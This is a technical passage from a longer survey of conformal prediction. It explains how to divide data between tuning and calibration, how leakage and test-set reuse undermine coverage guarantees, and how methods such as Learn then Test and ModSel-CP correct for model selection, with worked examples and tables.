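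Wu and colleagues report that the provisional threshold fell short of the 80% target in this run, but they do not give its coverage. The threshold of 6.42 covered 79.7% of the test images, and Bayesian quadrature, which used the same kind of structure, chose a threshold of 6.51 and covered 80.8%. If coverage changes at the same rate below 6.42, the provisional threshold would have covered roughly 77%.

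The measured 79.7% is slightly below the 80% target but consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over calibration sets and new cases. With about 2,000 calibration images, the rule's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The test set adds variation, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* points out, and with about 2,000 test images this also has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The combined standard deviation is 1.3 points, so about 40% of runs would measure 79.7% or less even though the average is 80%.

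A low average over many splits is harder to dismiss. On California house-price data, Wu and colleagues' recalibrated intervals covered 79.0% on average over 50 splits, about 2.4 standard errors below the same target. They report a dozen such averages across four datasets, so one this far off may still be due to chance, but it would justify checking the code.

Recalibration can also lower the threshold if the tuning examples happened to be harder than the calibration examples. On the diabetes data, the provisional and final thresholds gave intervals of the same average width.

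### The earlier version by Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues published the same design in 2022 under the name CP-Gen-Recal. It searches for the smallest empirically feasible sets on one sample, then keeps every parameter except the threshold and recomputes the threshold on a fresh sample. They note that resetting a threshold this way was already common. Their contributions include a bound, under some regularity conditions, on how much larger the final sets can be than the best ones in the class. The bound depends on how far coverage and set size on the tuning sample can be from their true values, and on the error in the recomputed threshold. A larger search can therefore still worsen set size, but not coverage.

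They tested the method on nine regression datasets with a 90% coverage target, using 70% of the data for training and 10% each for tuning, recalibration and testing. On the tuning data, they adjusted the last layer of a neural network that predicts the two ends of an interval. Over 100 random splits, average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.3% on every dataset. The intervals were shorter than those of the unadjusted network on all nine datasets, by more than 20% on six but by only 0.2% on one. In a smaller set of runs, the shorter intervals came with less even coverage, meaning that whether an interval contained the answer depended more on its length.

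Bai and colleagues also measured how much setting the threshold on a fresh sample changed coverage. In seven tasks that involved predicting the next state of a simulated physical system, they tuned the shape of a box with 4 to 45 sides on 20,000 examples. Coverage averaged 90.01% across the tasks with a fresh sample for the threshold and 89.98% without one. With this much data and so few parameters, skipping the fresh sample caused no detectable loss of coverage. Bai and colleagues still recommend using one when an exact guarantee matters.

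### What the split costs

Halving the calibration set increases the standard deviation of true coverage by a factor of about √2. At a 90% target, it is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.34 with 500. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which usually gives true coverage between 88% and 92%.

Splitting the data keeps average coverage on target for a user who needs only the marginal guarantee, but it makes the coverage of any single threshold less reliable. If the user needs the high-probability guarantee, the split leads to larger prediction sets. With δ = 5%, average coverage rises from 91.5% with 1,000 examples to 92.2% with 500, where the binomial formula requires the 462nd score.

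Wu and colleagues observed this second drawback when they combined Bayesian quadrature with a search. With a fixed structure and all 3,000 non-training images available for calibration, the prediction sets covered the true label 81.2% of the time and averaged 26.5 labels. When part of those images went to a search over 16 structures, coverage rose to 82.0% and the average set grew to 28.0 labels. They attribute the increase mainly to the smaller calibration set, but this explanation seems incomplete because calibrating on 2,000 images should raise coverage only to about 81.5%.

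The tuning set is worthwhile only if the search finds a better structure. On ImageNet-A, the search did not reduce the average set size, which was 25.3 labels with the search and 25.0 with a fixed structure and the same marginal guarantee. It did shrink the largest sets, lowering the 95th percentile of set size from 55.7 labels to 53.7. The 5% reduction in average set size that Wu and colleagues emphasise, relative to Bayesian quadrature with a fixed structure, comes from their method's weaker guarantee rather than from the search.

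Bai and colleagues' experiments are more favorable to splitting the data. On eight of the nine datasets, adding the tuning data to the training set gave longer intervals than using it for tuning. They also tuned the weights for combining nine image classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and set the threshold on another 10,000. The resulting sets averaged 1.51 labels, compared with 1.62 for an equally weighted combination that used all 20,000 photographs to set its threshold.

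### Dividing the data between tuning and calibration

Wu and colleagues varied the division of the roughly 3,000 non-training images in ImageNet-A, with 50 random splits for each ratio and an 80% target:

| Tuning/calibration ratio | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Average set size | Standard deviation of the 95th percentile of set size (labels) | Splits that chose the most common structure |
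|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 80.0% | 1.2 | 25.1 | 2.8 | 32% |
| 33/67 | 80.1% | 1.1 | 25.3 | 3.1 | 48% |
| 50/50 | 80.0% | 1.2 | 24.9 | 3.8 | 46% |
| 67/33 | 80.1% | 1.4 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 52% |
| 80/20 | 80.3% | 1.7 | 25.2 | 5.7 | 48% |

Average coverage stays close to the target at every ratio, as the guarantee implies. The spread of coverage grows as the calibration set shrinks, but this growth looks smaller in the table because the figures also include test-set noise. The standard deviation of true coverage, calculated from the Beta distribution, doubles from 0.8 points at 20/80 to 1.6 at 80/20.

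Wu and colleagues advise enlarging the tuning set until repeated splits of the tuning data mostly lead to the same structure, and using the remaining data for calibration. If one candidate is clearly the best, a small tuning set is enough. For ImageNet-A they favor 33/67, where the share of splits that lead to the most common structure has nearly levelled off.

The evidence for that ratio is thin. With 50 splits, each share in the last column has a standard error of about seven points, so even the rise from 32% to 48% could be chance. In another of their tables, the most common structure at the 33/67 ratio was chosen in only 40% of splits. More importantly, an unstable choice did no visible harm, because the leading structures produced sets of almost the same size. With the 20/80 split, the size of the large sets varied least, and the average size was no worse than with the other splits.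 Whether more tuning data would make the sets smaller may be a better criterion than whether it would make the choice of structure more stable.

Wu and colleagues prove that tuning on a large enough set selects a nearly optimal rule, but the sizes their theory requires are impractical. They used 1,000 images to search over 16 structures with 80 thresholds each. To estimate every candidate's coverage to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 14,400 images. Estimating every average set size to within one label requires about 226,000.

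Examples held out for calibration cannot be used to train the model. In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) study how to divide the data so that regression intervals are as short as possible. More training data reduce the model's errors, while more calibration data reduce the error in the threshold, and the best split balances the two. For linear regression, the average interval is shortest when the two sets grow in proportion to each other. Methods whose errors fall more slowly as data are added need a larger share for training. With a kernel method and five input features, for example, the training set should grow in proportion to the calibration set's size raised to the power 2.25. These results give growth rates but not the ratio itself, so Das and colleagues estimate the ratio by comparing interval lengths on small subsamples.

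That estimate reintroduces a mild form of the original problem, because the subsamples can include examples later used for calibration. Choosing a single ratio this way probably reduces coverage very little, but the exact guarantee requires choosing the ratio on data that will not be used for calibration.

### How the separation fails in practice

The simplest mistake is to deploy the provisional threshold, for instance because the code saves it together with the chosen structure. Anyone with the calibration data can easily detect this by recomputing the threshold. The deployed value must equal a specific calibration score, such as the 1,601st smallest of 2,000 at an 80% target.

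Reuse of the calibration set is harder to notice when a researcher changes the score after seeing the results. If the sets turn out too large and the researcher recalibrates with another score on the same examples, the calibration set becomes a second tuning set, and coverage falls as it does in any other search. The loss appears only on fresh data, because the rank formula fixes coverage on the calibration set in advance. A researcher could find the cause in a log of every computation on the calibration set. Changing the target coverage level has a similar effect. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that the guarantee no longer holds if a user picks a different level after seeing the size of the sets.

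Liu and colleagues present SpeedCP with a separate sample for choosing its two settings, but in their experiments they chose the settings by cross-validation on the calibration set. They acknowledge that this can distort coverage slightly. They also tried using half of the calibration set to choose the settings and the other half to calibrate, and the prediction sets were similar in size.

A third failure is redrawing the random split until the result looks good. Suppose the structure is fixed, the target is 90%, and a researcher repeatedly divides 2,000 examples into equal calibration and test halves. By the normal approximation, keeping the lowest threshold from ten splits reduces true coverage to about 89%. Coverage on the test half would be about 88%, because the easy examples that lowered the threshold are in the calibration half. If the researcher keeps the split with the highest test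 coverage, that coverage is about 92%, while true coverage is about 91%. In either case, reporting the results of all ten splits would show that the chosen split is an extreme one.

Test data can also leak into the search, even without their labels, because set size depends only on the inputs. *Weighted Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Classification* (2024) compares four ways of splitting the data when tuning the weights used to combine several scores. Two of them choose weights that make the sets small on the test inputs, which the paper calls "data leakage". The average set size is then likely to be smaller on those inputs than on new ones.

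Near-copies of training photographs in the calibration set can make coverage on new photographs lower than intended, even when the researcher follows every step. Suppose 20% of the calibration photographs are near-copies, and the model gives all of their true labels scores below the threshold. A threshold that covers 90% of the calibration set then covers only 87.5% of the other photographs, which are the ones new photographs will resemble. A test set from the same collection contains the same share of near-copies, so its measured coverage is also about 90%. To find the problem, the researcher has to measure coverage separately on photographs without a near-copy in the training set, or collect new photographs.

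Grouped examples, such as ten photographs each of 100 animals, have the same effect if one animal's photographs end up in both the training and the calibration set. Assigning whole animals to one set or the other prevents this, but it doesn't make a photograph of a new animal exchangeable with calibration photographs that come in sets of ten. Split conformal prediction requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable given the training data (*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, 2026). The rule also tends to cover or miss all of an animal's photographs together, so a few animals account for most of the misses. If the correlation between photographs of the same animal is 0.5, the standard deviation of true coverage at a 90% target is about 2.2 points for 1,000 photographs, instead of 0.95. Calibrating on one randomly chosen photograph per animal restores exchangeability,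 but it leaves only 100 scores for setting the threshold.

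## Correcting for a search without a second split

Splitting 100 labelled photographs in half leaves 50 for choosing a model and 50 for setting its threshold. With 50 calibration examples, the true coverage of a 90% rule has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Several methods use all 100 photographs for both steps and still give a guarantee. Some of them return every possible answer at this sample size, while others return sets only slightly larger than those of the best single model.

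### A stricter target on the tuning sample

The most direct remedy is to keep the search unchanged but require more than 90% coverage on the sample. If no candidate's empirical coverage exceeds its true coverage by more than a margin ε, then requiring an empirical coverage of at least 1−α+ε ensures a true coverage of at least 1−α.

Wu and colleagues obtain the margin by applying Hoeffding's inequality to every candidate, as described earlier. They bound each candidate's average set size, after rescaling, as well as its coverage, so N candidate rules give 2N estimates, each of which can err in either direction. With a permitted failure probability of δ, the result is

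ε = √(ln(4N/δ)/(2n)), or equivalently n = ln(4N/δ)/(2ε²).

With 1,600 candidate rules, a margin of 2 percentage points and δ = 5%, the logarithm is 11.76 and the formula gives a sample size of about 14,700 examples. With 100 photographs, the margin would be 24 percentage points. A 90% target permits only 10% misses, so even a rule that missed nothing would fail.

The stricter target also makes the sets larger. At a margin of two points, a candidate must cover 92% of the sample, and one with true coverage of 93% may fail because its coverage on the sample could be as low as 91%. Wu and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the selected sets are nearly as small as those of the best candidate with true coverage of at least 94%.

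### Why only structures need counting

If the 1,600 candidates consist of 20 structures with 80 thresholds each, counting all of them makes the correction larger than necessary. For one structure, empirical and true coverage both rise with the threshold. Suppose they differ by at most one percentage point at the thresholds where true coverage is 90% and 91%. At any threshold in between, true coverage lies between 90% and 91% and empirical coverage between 89% and 92%, so they differ by at most two points, however many thresholds are tried in that range.

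The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality makes this argument precise, and it requires no more examples than Hoeffding's inequality does at a single threshold. The correction then has to count only structures, so K = 20 replaces N. If the researcher needs the margin only for coverage, the required sample at ε = 0.02 falls from about 13,800 examples to 8,400.

Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, an earlier version of *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets*, use the same inequality to bound average coverage. A simple union bound says that the narrowest of K sets has coverage of at least 1−Kα, which is zero for ten models at a 90% target. Their theorem improves this to

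(1 + 1/n)(1−α) − (√(ln(2K)/2) + 1/3)/√n,

which is 75% for ten models and 100 examples. They call the uncorrected search "efficiency first" and the version that resets the threshold on a separate split "validity first". With the separate split, the width is close to the minimum only under smoothness conditions that they consider hard to verify.

### Why the adjusted method returns infinite intervals

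Liang and colleagues turn Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound into a correction that they call YK-adjust. It runs the uncorrected search with a smaller permitted miss rate, chosen so that the bound equals the original target:

α̃ = α − (√(ln(2K)/2) + 1/3 − (1−α)/√n) / (√n·(1 + 1/n)).

For two models, 100 examples and α = 0.1, the calculation is as follows:

1. √(ln(4)/2) is 0.833, and adding 1/3 gives 1.166.
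2. Subtracting 0.9/10 leaves 1.076.
3. Dividing by 10 × 1.01 gives a correction of 0.107.
4. The adjusted miss rate is 0.1 − 0.107, or about −0.7%.

A negative miss rate requires coverage above 100%, so the method returns the whole real line. With two models, the interval is infinite until there are 136 examples, at which point the threshold is the highest score in the sample. The correction is 10.7 points, although choosing between two equally good, independent models lowers coverage by only about 1.7 points at n = 100, as calculated earlier.

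### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate rule, the null hypothesis is that its true miss rate exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of misses if the true miss rate were exactly α, so a small p-value is evidence that the rule is safe. The procedure must keep the probability of passing any unsafe rule at or below δ.

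The Bonferroni correction accounts for the search by testing each of N rules at level δ/N. The alternative is to test the rules one after another at the full level δ, in an order chosen without using the calibration data, and to stop at the first failure.

Suppose a researcher has five rules whose thresholds are already fixed, and has used the training data to order them from most to least cautious. The researcher then tests the rules on 100 photographs with α = 10% and δ = 5%.

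| Rule | Average labels per set | Misses in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni, p ≤ 1% | Fixed order, p ≤ 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1 | 0.03% | Passes | Passes |
| B | 2.6 | 3 | 0.8% | Passes | Passes |
| C | 2.2 | 4 | 2.4% | Fails | Passes |
| D | 1.9 | 6 | 11.7% | Fails | Fails, and testing stops |
| E | 1.8 | 4 | 2.4% | Fails | Not tested |

Bonferroni lets the researcher deploy rule B, and the fixed order lets them deploy rule C. The researcher can use the same photographs to choose the passing rule with the smallest sets, because the guarantee applies to all the passing rules at once. Rule E has the smallest sets and as few misses as rule C, but the fixed order excludes it because it comes after a rule that failed. It would have passed under a different order, so a poor order can make the prediction sets larger, but it never invalidates the guarantee.

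As with nested sets, testing in a fixed order doesn't require dividing δ, because every error requires the same event. The procedure can pass a rule whose true miss rate exceeds 10% only if it passes the first such rule in the order, which happens with probability at most 5%.

A search over models and thresholds can combine the two corrections. The researcher divides δ among the models and, within each model, tests thresholds from the highest down. With ten models and 100 photographs, each model's tests use a level of 0.5%, which allows two misses, so the threshold is the 98th smallest score. With a single fixed model, it would be the 96th. If the researcher instead divided δ among 1,000 combinations of ten models and 100 thresholds, only rules with no misses would pass.

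If the ten models are equally good and independent, the one with the lowest 98th score has true coverage of about 94% on average, with a 1.9% chance of falling below 90%. As with a single threshold, the exact binomial calculation needs far fewer examples than a Hoeffding margin. For 20 structures and a margin of two points, the normal approximation gives about 1,800 examples, compared with the 8,400 above.

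The method also handles losses other than misses, including those that can rise as the sets grow. For bounded losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend p-values that combine the inequalities of Hoeffding and Bentkus. For ordinary coverage, these are more cautious than the exact binomial calculation. With them, four misses in 100 would have a p-value of 6.4%, so rule C would fail. With several settings there may be no natural order, and their general procedure for finding one splits the data, which the researcher wanted to avoid.

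### Including the new case in the selection

ModSel-CP, developed by Liang and colleagues, is designed to give marginal coverage without a margin or a test. It includes the new case in the selection, which restores the symmetry that an uncorrected search breaks. The new case's true answer is unknown, so the method tries every possible answer y in turn.

For absolute errors, 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the definition is as follows:

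1. Add the new input with the trial answer y to the calibration data, making 101 examples.
2. For each model, find the 91st smallest of its 101 errors.
3. Select the model for which this value is lowest.
4. Include y in the prediction set if its error under the selected model is at or below that model's 91st smallest error.

Let y be the true answer. The selection then depends on all 101 examples but not on their order. Under the selected model, at least 91 of the 101 errors are at or below the threshold. If the examples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the set contains the true answer with probability at least 91/101, regardless of how many models were compared.

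The researcher does not actually have to repeat the selection for infinitely many values of y. Adding one error to a model's list of 100 can lower its 91st smallest value at most to the old 90th, and cannot raise it. The prediction set therefore has a simple form, apart from ties:

1. Find the model with the lowest 91st smallest error on the 100 calibration examples, and call that error t.
2. Keep this model and every rival whose 90th smallest error is at or below t.
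3. For a new input x, return every answer within t of at least one kept model's prediction.

If y is further than t from all these predictions, no other model's threshold can fall below t, so the originally selected model stays selected and excludes y. If y is within t of one of the predictions, the model that made it has a threshold of at most t. Any model that would exclude y keeps its old 91st smallest error as its threshold, which is at least t, so it cannot be selected.

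Suppose three models predict an animal's weight. The 91st smallest errors are 2.00 kg for model A, 2.05 kg for B and 2.40 kg for C, and the 90th smallest are 1.95, 1.98 and 2.30 kg. The search picks model A, with t = 2.00. B stays as a close rival, and C drops out. If A predicts 30 kg and B predicts 31 kg for a new animal, the set runs from 28 to 33 kg, compared with 28 to 32 kg for A alone. If their predictions differed by more than 4 kg, the set would be two separate intervals.

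The extra width therefore depends on how much the nearly optimal models' predictions differ at the new input. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that, with high probability, the set lies inside the selected model's interval if each end is extended by the largest difference among those predictions. If the candidates are sparse linear models and one of them is correct, this extension shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The user has to keep all the nearly optimal models running, since each new input requires a prediction from every one. In classification, the method tries each label.

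### The leave-one-out version

The second version, ModSel-CP-LOO, restores symmetry by scoring each example with a model selected without it. For a trial answer y, each calibration example gets its score from the model selected on the other 99 and the new case, and the new case gets its score from the model selected on the 100 calibration examples. When the scores are absolute errors, y enters the set if the new case's score is at or below the 91st smallest of the 100 calibration scores.

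All 101 examples receive the same treatment, so their scores are exchangeable and the usual rank argument applies. The computation is more complicated because the models selected for the calibration examples can change with y. Liang and colleagues found that both versions gave similar widths, and they recommend ModSel-CP because it is simpler.

### Results on the protein data

On the protein data described earlier, with 400 models and 500 examples for selection and calibration, the best single model had an average interval width of 14.01. The corrected methods gave these results at a 90% target:

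| Method | Average coverage | Average width | Extra width over the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSel-CP | 89.9% | 14.18 | 1% |
| ModSel-CP-LOO | 89.9% | 14.14 | 1% |
| Separate calibration split | 90.2% | 14.44 | 3% |
| YK-adjust | 99.2% | 19.76 | 41% |

The first three coverage figures have standard errors of 0.4 points, so all three are consistent with 90%. YK-adjust covers so much because its formula selects the second-highest of the 500 scores.

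ModSel-CP's intervals were about 2% narrower than those from splitting. This difference is roughly two standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent, so it is probably real, though small. With 500 examples, a researcher might reasonably prefer the split, which is easier to run and leaves only one model to maintain. The case for ModSel-CP is stronger with less data. In simulations with 100 examples, both of its versions tended to give narrower intervals than splitting, and sometimes narrower than the best single model.

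### Choosing a set separately for each input

ModSel-CP compares models by their average performance. Hegazy and colleagues let the choice of model depend on the input, which can help when different models work well in different regions of the input space. As their examples showed earlier, taking the smallest set for each input can destroy coverage. They therefore choose the model at random and limit how strongly the choice can favour small sets.

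The researcher fixes a reference probability bᵢ for each of K sets in advance, for example 1/K. After seeing the new input and the sizes of all the sets there, the rule may select set i with any probability pᵢ up to e^η·bᵢ, where η controls how far the sizes can influence the choice. If each set misses with probability at most α, then

P(selected set misses) = Σᵢ E[pᵢ·1{set i misses}] ≤ e^η·Σᵢ bᵢ·P(set i misses) ≤ e^η·α.

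This rule may use everything about the sets at the new input, and the sets may come from the same calibration data. Only the reference probabilities must be independent of the information it uses. The MinSE version minimises the expected set size within these limits. With ten sets, equal reference probabilities and e^η = 2, it selects one of the five smallest sets at random, and each set needs 95% coverage for the selected one to have 90%. If e^η = 10, the rule always selects the smallest set, but each set then needs 99% coverage, as with a Bonferroni correction.

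In one example, the answer is |x| plus noise, and two models predict x and −x, so each is accurate on half of the inputs. Selecting between them with e^η = 2 gave smaller sets on average, even after the sets were enlarged to restore coverage; either model alone gave sets about 30% larger at the same coverage. When the sets have similar sizes everywhere, selection does little to shrink them, and the correction mostly makes them larger.

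The random choice can also give the same input different sets on different occasions. A weighted majority vote removes this randomness but doubles the guaranteed limit on the miss rate.

Hegazy and colleagues propose a less conservative version for split conformal prediction. It selects a model for each calibration input, records the rank of that example's score under the selected model, and uses the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these m ranks for new inputs. The restriction on the selection rule is much stricter here. The rule may use the input and set sizes computed from auxiliary data, but it may not otherwise use the calibration data, so the method needs a second split.

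The theorem for this version also needs a small correction. Its guarantee can fail when there is one calibration example, a 50% target, and two equally common kinds of input, with two models that each predict a different kind badly. If the rule always selects the model that is bad for the new input, the set misses when the new and calibration examples are of different kinds and covers half the time when they are of the same kind, so coverage is 25%. The error arises because the recorded ranks leave out the new score. Using the next higher rank restores the guarantee. Without this change, coverage falls short by at most (K−1)/(m+1) for K models and m calibration examples, which is 0.9 percentage points for ten models and 1,000 examples.

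In experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one, the version with the extra split gave the shortest intervals. Both it and ModSel-CP had coverage close to the 90% target, while MinSE's coverage was above the target. Hegazy and colleagues trained each model on only some regions of the input space, which favours choosing a model separately for each input.

### Tuning the coverage level by leaving one example out

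A researcher may also want to tune the coverage level. A physician who receives seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage might prefer three at 98%. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, train a small neural network to choose the permitted miss rate α̃ for each input. They get n training cases from n calibration examples by treating each example in turn as the new case and the others as its calibration set. The network learns to balance small sets against a low α̃.

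Leaving one example out does not make the result valid by itself. The guarantee comes from an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1. Theirs divides the new case's score by the average of all n+1 scores. For exchangeable examples and non-negative scores, its average is exactly 1, because the n+1 such ratios always add up to n+1. The prediction set keeps the answers for which the ratio is below 1/α̃. A miss therefore means that the ratio is at least 1/α̃, which gives

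E[1{miss}/α̃] ≤ 1,

however the network chooses α̃.

This is weaker than a guarantee of 90% coverage. Suppose the network chooses a miss rate of 2% for half of the inputs and 18% for the rest, an average of 10%. The inequality still allows no misses in the first half and 36% in the second, for an overall miss rate of 18%. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), by the same authors, chooses the miss rate to satisfy a limit on set size and uses leave-one-out only to estimate the resulting coverage.

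The flexibility also makes the sets larger. Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which contains images in ten classes, using 100 calibration images. At their most cautious setting, sets averaged 1.63 labels, compared with 1.92 for the same e-value with a constant miss rate and 1.18 for standard conformal prediction at that rate. The score function must also be fixed in advance, so the method cannot correct for a search over models on the same data.

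### Costs and guarantees compared

The size figures below use a 90% target. For methods with a high-probability guarantee, δ is 5%.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Computation | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform margin, counting structures | Independent draws; class of candidates fixed in advance | High-probability | One pass over the candidates | Every answer for ten models with fewer than 300 examples |
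| YK-adjust | Independent draws; finite number of models | Marginal | One pass over the models | Infinite for two models with fewer than 136 examples; 41% wider than the best model on proteins |
| Learn then Test, exact binomial | Independent draws; candidates and order fixed in advance | High-probability | One p-value per candidate tested | 98th smallest score for ten models and 100 examples |
| ModSel-CP | Exchangeable data; models trained on other data | Marginal | Predictions from all close rivals for each input | 1% wider than the best model on proteins |
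| ModSel-CP-LOO | Exchangeable data; models trained on other data | Marginal | Repeated selection with one example left out | 1% wider than the best model on proteins |
| MinSE | Each set valid on its own; reference probabilities fixed in advance | Marginal, averaged over the random choice | All K sets and a small optimisation for each input | With e^η = 2, each set needs 95% coverage |
| Adaptive coverage level | Exchangeable data; non-negative score fixed in advance | Ratio of misses to the stated miss rate averages at most 1 | Training a small network on n leave-one-out cases | 38% larger than standard sets on CIFAR-10 at the most cautious setting |

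## Measuring and reporting coverage on fresh data

To measure the coverage of a finished rule, a researcher needs a test set of labelled examples that were not used for training, tuning or calibration. Even then, 90% coverage on 100 test photographs is compatible with a true coverage from 82% to 95%. If the researcher adjusts the rule after seeing the test result, the test set becomes another tuning set.

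### An exact interval for one rule

If the rule is fixed and the m test photographs are independent draws, the rule covers each with the same probability p, its true coverage. The number covered then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of measured coverage is √(p(1−p)/m). At 90% coverage, this is 3 percentage points with 100 photographs and 0.95 points with 1,000.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. If the rule covers K photographs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p that gives a 2.5% probability of covering K or more. The upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% probability of covering K or fewer. The interval runs from 82.4% to 95.1% for 90 covered photographs out of 100, and from 88.0% to 91.8% for 900 out of 1,000.

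To show with 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%, observed coverage must be higher than 90%. At least 96 of 100 test photographs must be covered, or 916 of 1,000. These numbers match the ranks for the high-probability guarantee because both come from the same binomial calculation. A rule calibrated only for marginal coverage will usually fail this test. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, it passes about 12% of the time.

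### Test noise and calibration noise

The interval describes the coverage of one rule. If the researcher drew new calibration and test sets, measured coverage would change because the new threshold would have a different true coverage and the new test photographs would be easier or harder.

Angelopoulos and Bates combine the two in one distribution. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, true coverage follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution derived earlier. Given a true coverage of p, the number of covered test cases is binomial. Averaging the binomial probabilities over the Beta density f gives

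P(K = j) = (m choose j) ∫₀¹ pʲ (1−p)^(m−j) f(p) dp,

which is the beta-binomial distribution. With μ = k/(n+1), the variance of measured coverage K/m is the sum of two parts:

- μ(1−μ)/(n+2), from the calibration set
- μ(1−μ)(n+1)/((n+2)m), from the test set

With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test examples and a 90% target, random variation in each set contributes a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points to measured coverage, and the combined standard deviation is 1.34 points. A larger test set reduces only the test set's contribution. With 100 calibration examples, increasing the test set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples lowers the combined standard deviation only from 3.10 to 2.97 points.

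*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* derives the same distribution by counting ranks, which requires exchangeability but not independence. The rule covers the first new case with probability k/(n+1). After i new cases, of which it covered j, it covers the next with probability (k+j)/(n+1+i). For the 100 calibration photographs, this probability starts at 91/101, or 90.1%. If the rule then covers only 80 of the first 100 new photographs, the probability falls to 171/201, or 85.1%, because the low coverage suggests that the threshold is too low.

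### What resplitting one dataset can check

Researchers can rarely collect new data each time they repeat a coverage measurement. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest computing all the scores once, randomly splitting them into calibration and test halves many times, and comparing the average measured coverage with its theoretical value. For R independent repetitions, the standard deviation of this average is that of one repetition divided by √R.

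Repeated splits of one dataset are not independent samples from the population. Two random halves of the same 2,000 photographs have about half their photographs in common, so their thresholds tend to be too low or too high together, and the true coverages of those thresholds have a correlation of about one half. Averaging more splits cannot bring the standard deviation of the average true coverage below about 0.67 percentage points, because the 2,000 photographs may be unusually easy or hard.

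If the score function is fixed and no scores tie, coverage on a split depends only on which score ranks fall in which half. The measured coverages therefore follow the beta-binomial distribution for any 2,000 photographs, even a badly unrepresentative collection. This makes resplitting a good way to test the code, but it does not test coverage in the population. If the researcher also refits the model or repeats a search in every split, the measured coverages can be correlated, and dividing their standard deviation by √R, where R is the number of splits, may understate the error in their average.

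Resplitting can also exaggerate how often a high-probability guarantee fails. Hulsman points out that a finite test set adds variance, which biases the estimated failure rate. With 1,000 calibration examples, using the 916th smallest score as the threshold gives true coverage below 90% just under 5% of the time. Coverage measured on 1,000 test examples falls below 90% in about 11% of repetitions.

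### Judging a reported 89%

Whether measured coverage of 89% indicates a fault depends on the sample sizes and on whether it is a single result or an average. The probabilities below assume split conformal prediction with a 90% target and no tied scores.

| Reported result | Calibration examples | Test examples | Chance that a valid procedure gives 89% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 100 | 41% |
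| One run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 23% |
| One run | 1,000 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Average of 50 independent runs | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| Average of 50 independent runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | Less than one in a million |

In the third row, the exact interval for the rule's true coverage is 88.4% to 89.6%. This rule almost certainly covers less than 90% of new cases, but the procedure may still be working correctly, because marginal coverage allows individual rules to fall short. If the researcher had promised 90% with δ = 5% and used the 916th score, a result this low would occur only about 0.6% of the time, and a fault in the procedure would be the better explanation.

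The size of an average shortfall can suggest its cause. With 100 calibration examples, using the 90th score as the threshold gives average coverage of about 89.1%, so an average near that value may mean the code left out the one-score correction. Separating 89.1% from 90.1% by three standard errors takes about 160 independent runs with 100 test examples each. With 1,000 calibration examples, leaving out the correction would lower average coverage by only 0.1 points, so an average of 89.0% would suggest a search on the calibration data, a difference between the calibration and test populations, or another error in the code.

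Coverage well above the target also needs an explanation. Tied scores can cause it, which is harmless, but it can also happen because the model was trained on some of the test examples.

### When the test set becomes tuning data

Suppose a rule's true coverage is 88%, and the researcher accepts it if it covers at least 90 of 100 test photographs. The rule will pass by luck 33% of the time. If it fails, the researcher changes the score, recalibrates and tests again on the same photographs. If five versions all have a true coverage of 88% and their test errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Real versions resemble each other, so the chance is usually lower, but the interval for the accepted version's coverage is still too optimistic.

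Changing a rule after a bad result is reasonable. The researcher can add the old test set to the tuning data and measure the new version on fresh examples. If five versions are ready before the test, the researcher can instead test them all on the same test set and report a 99% confidence interval for each version's coverage. This keeps the chance that any of the five intervals is wrong at or below 5%.

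Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this kind of reuse inflates accuracy. They tested eight network architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per architecture. In each run, they drew a new random split, trained models with 30 random configurations, and picked the best configuration twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. They trained 36,000 models in total.

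The validation and test sets were random halves of the same held-out data, so choices tuned on either half should be equally good on new cases, on average. The reported difference in test accuracy between the two choices therefore estimates how far test-set tuning overstates accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation across architectures (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
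|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digit signals) | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |

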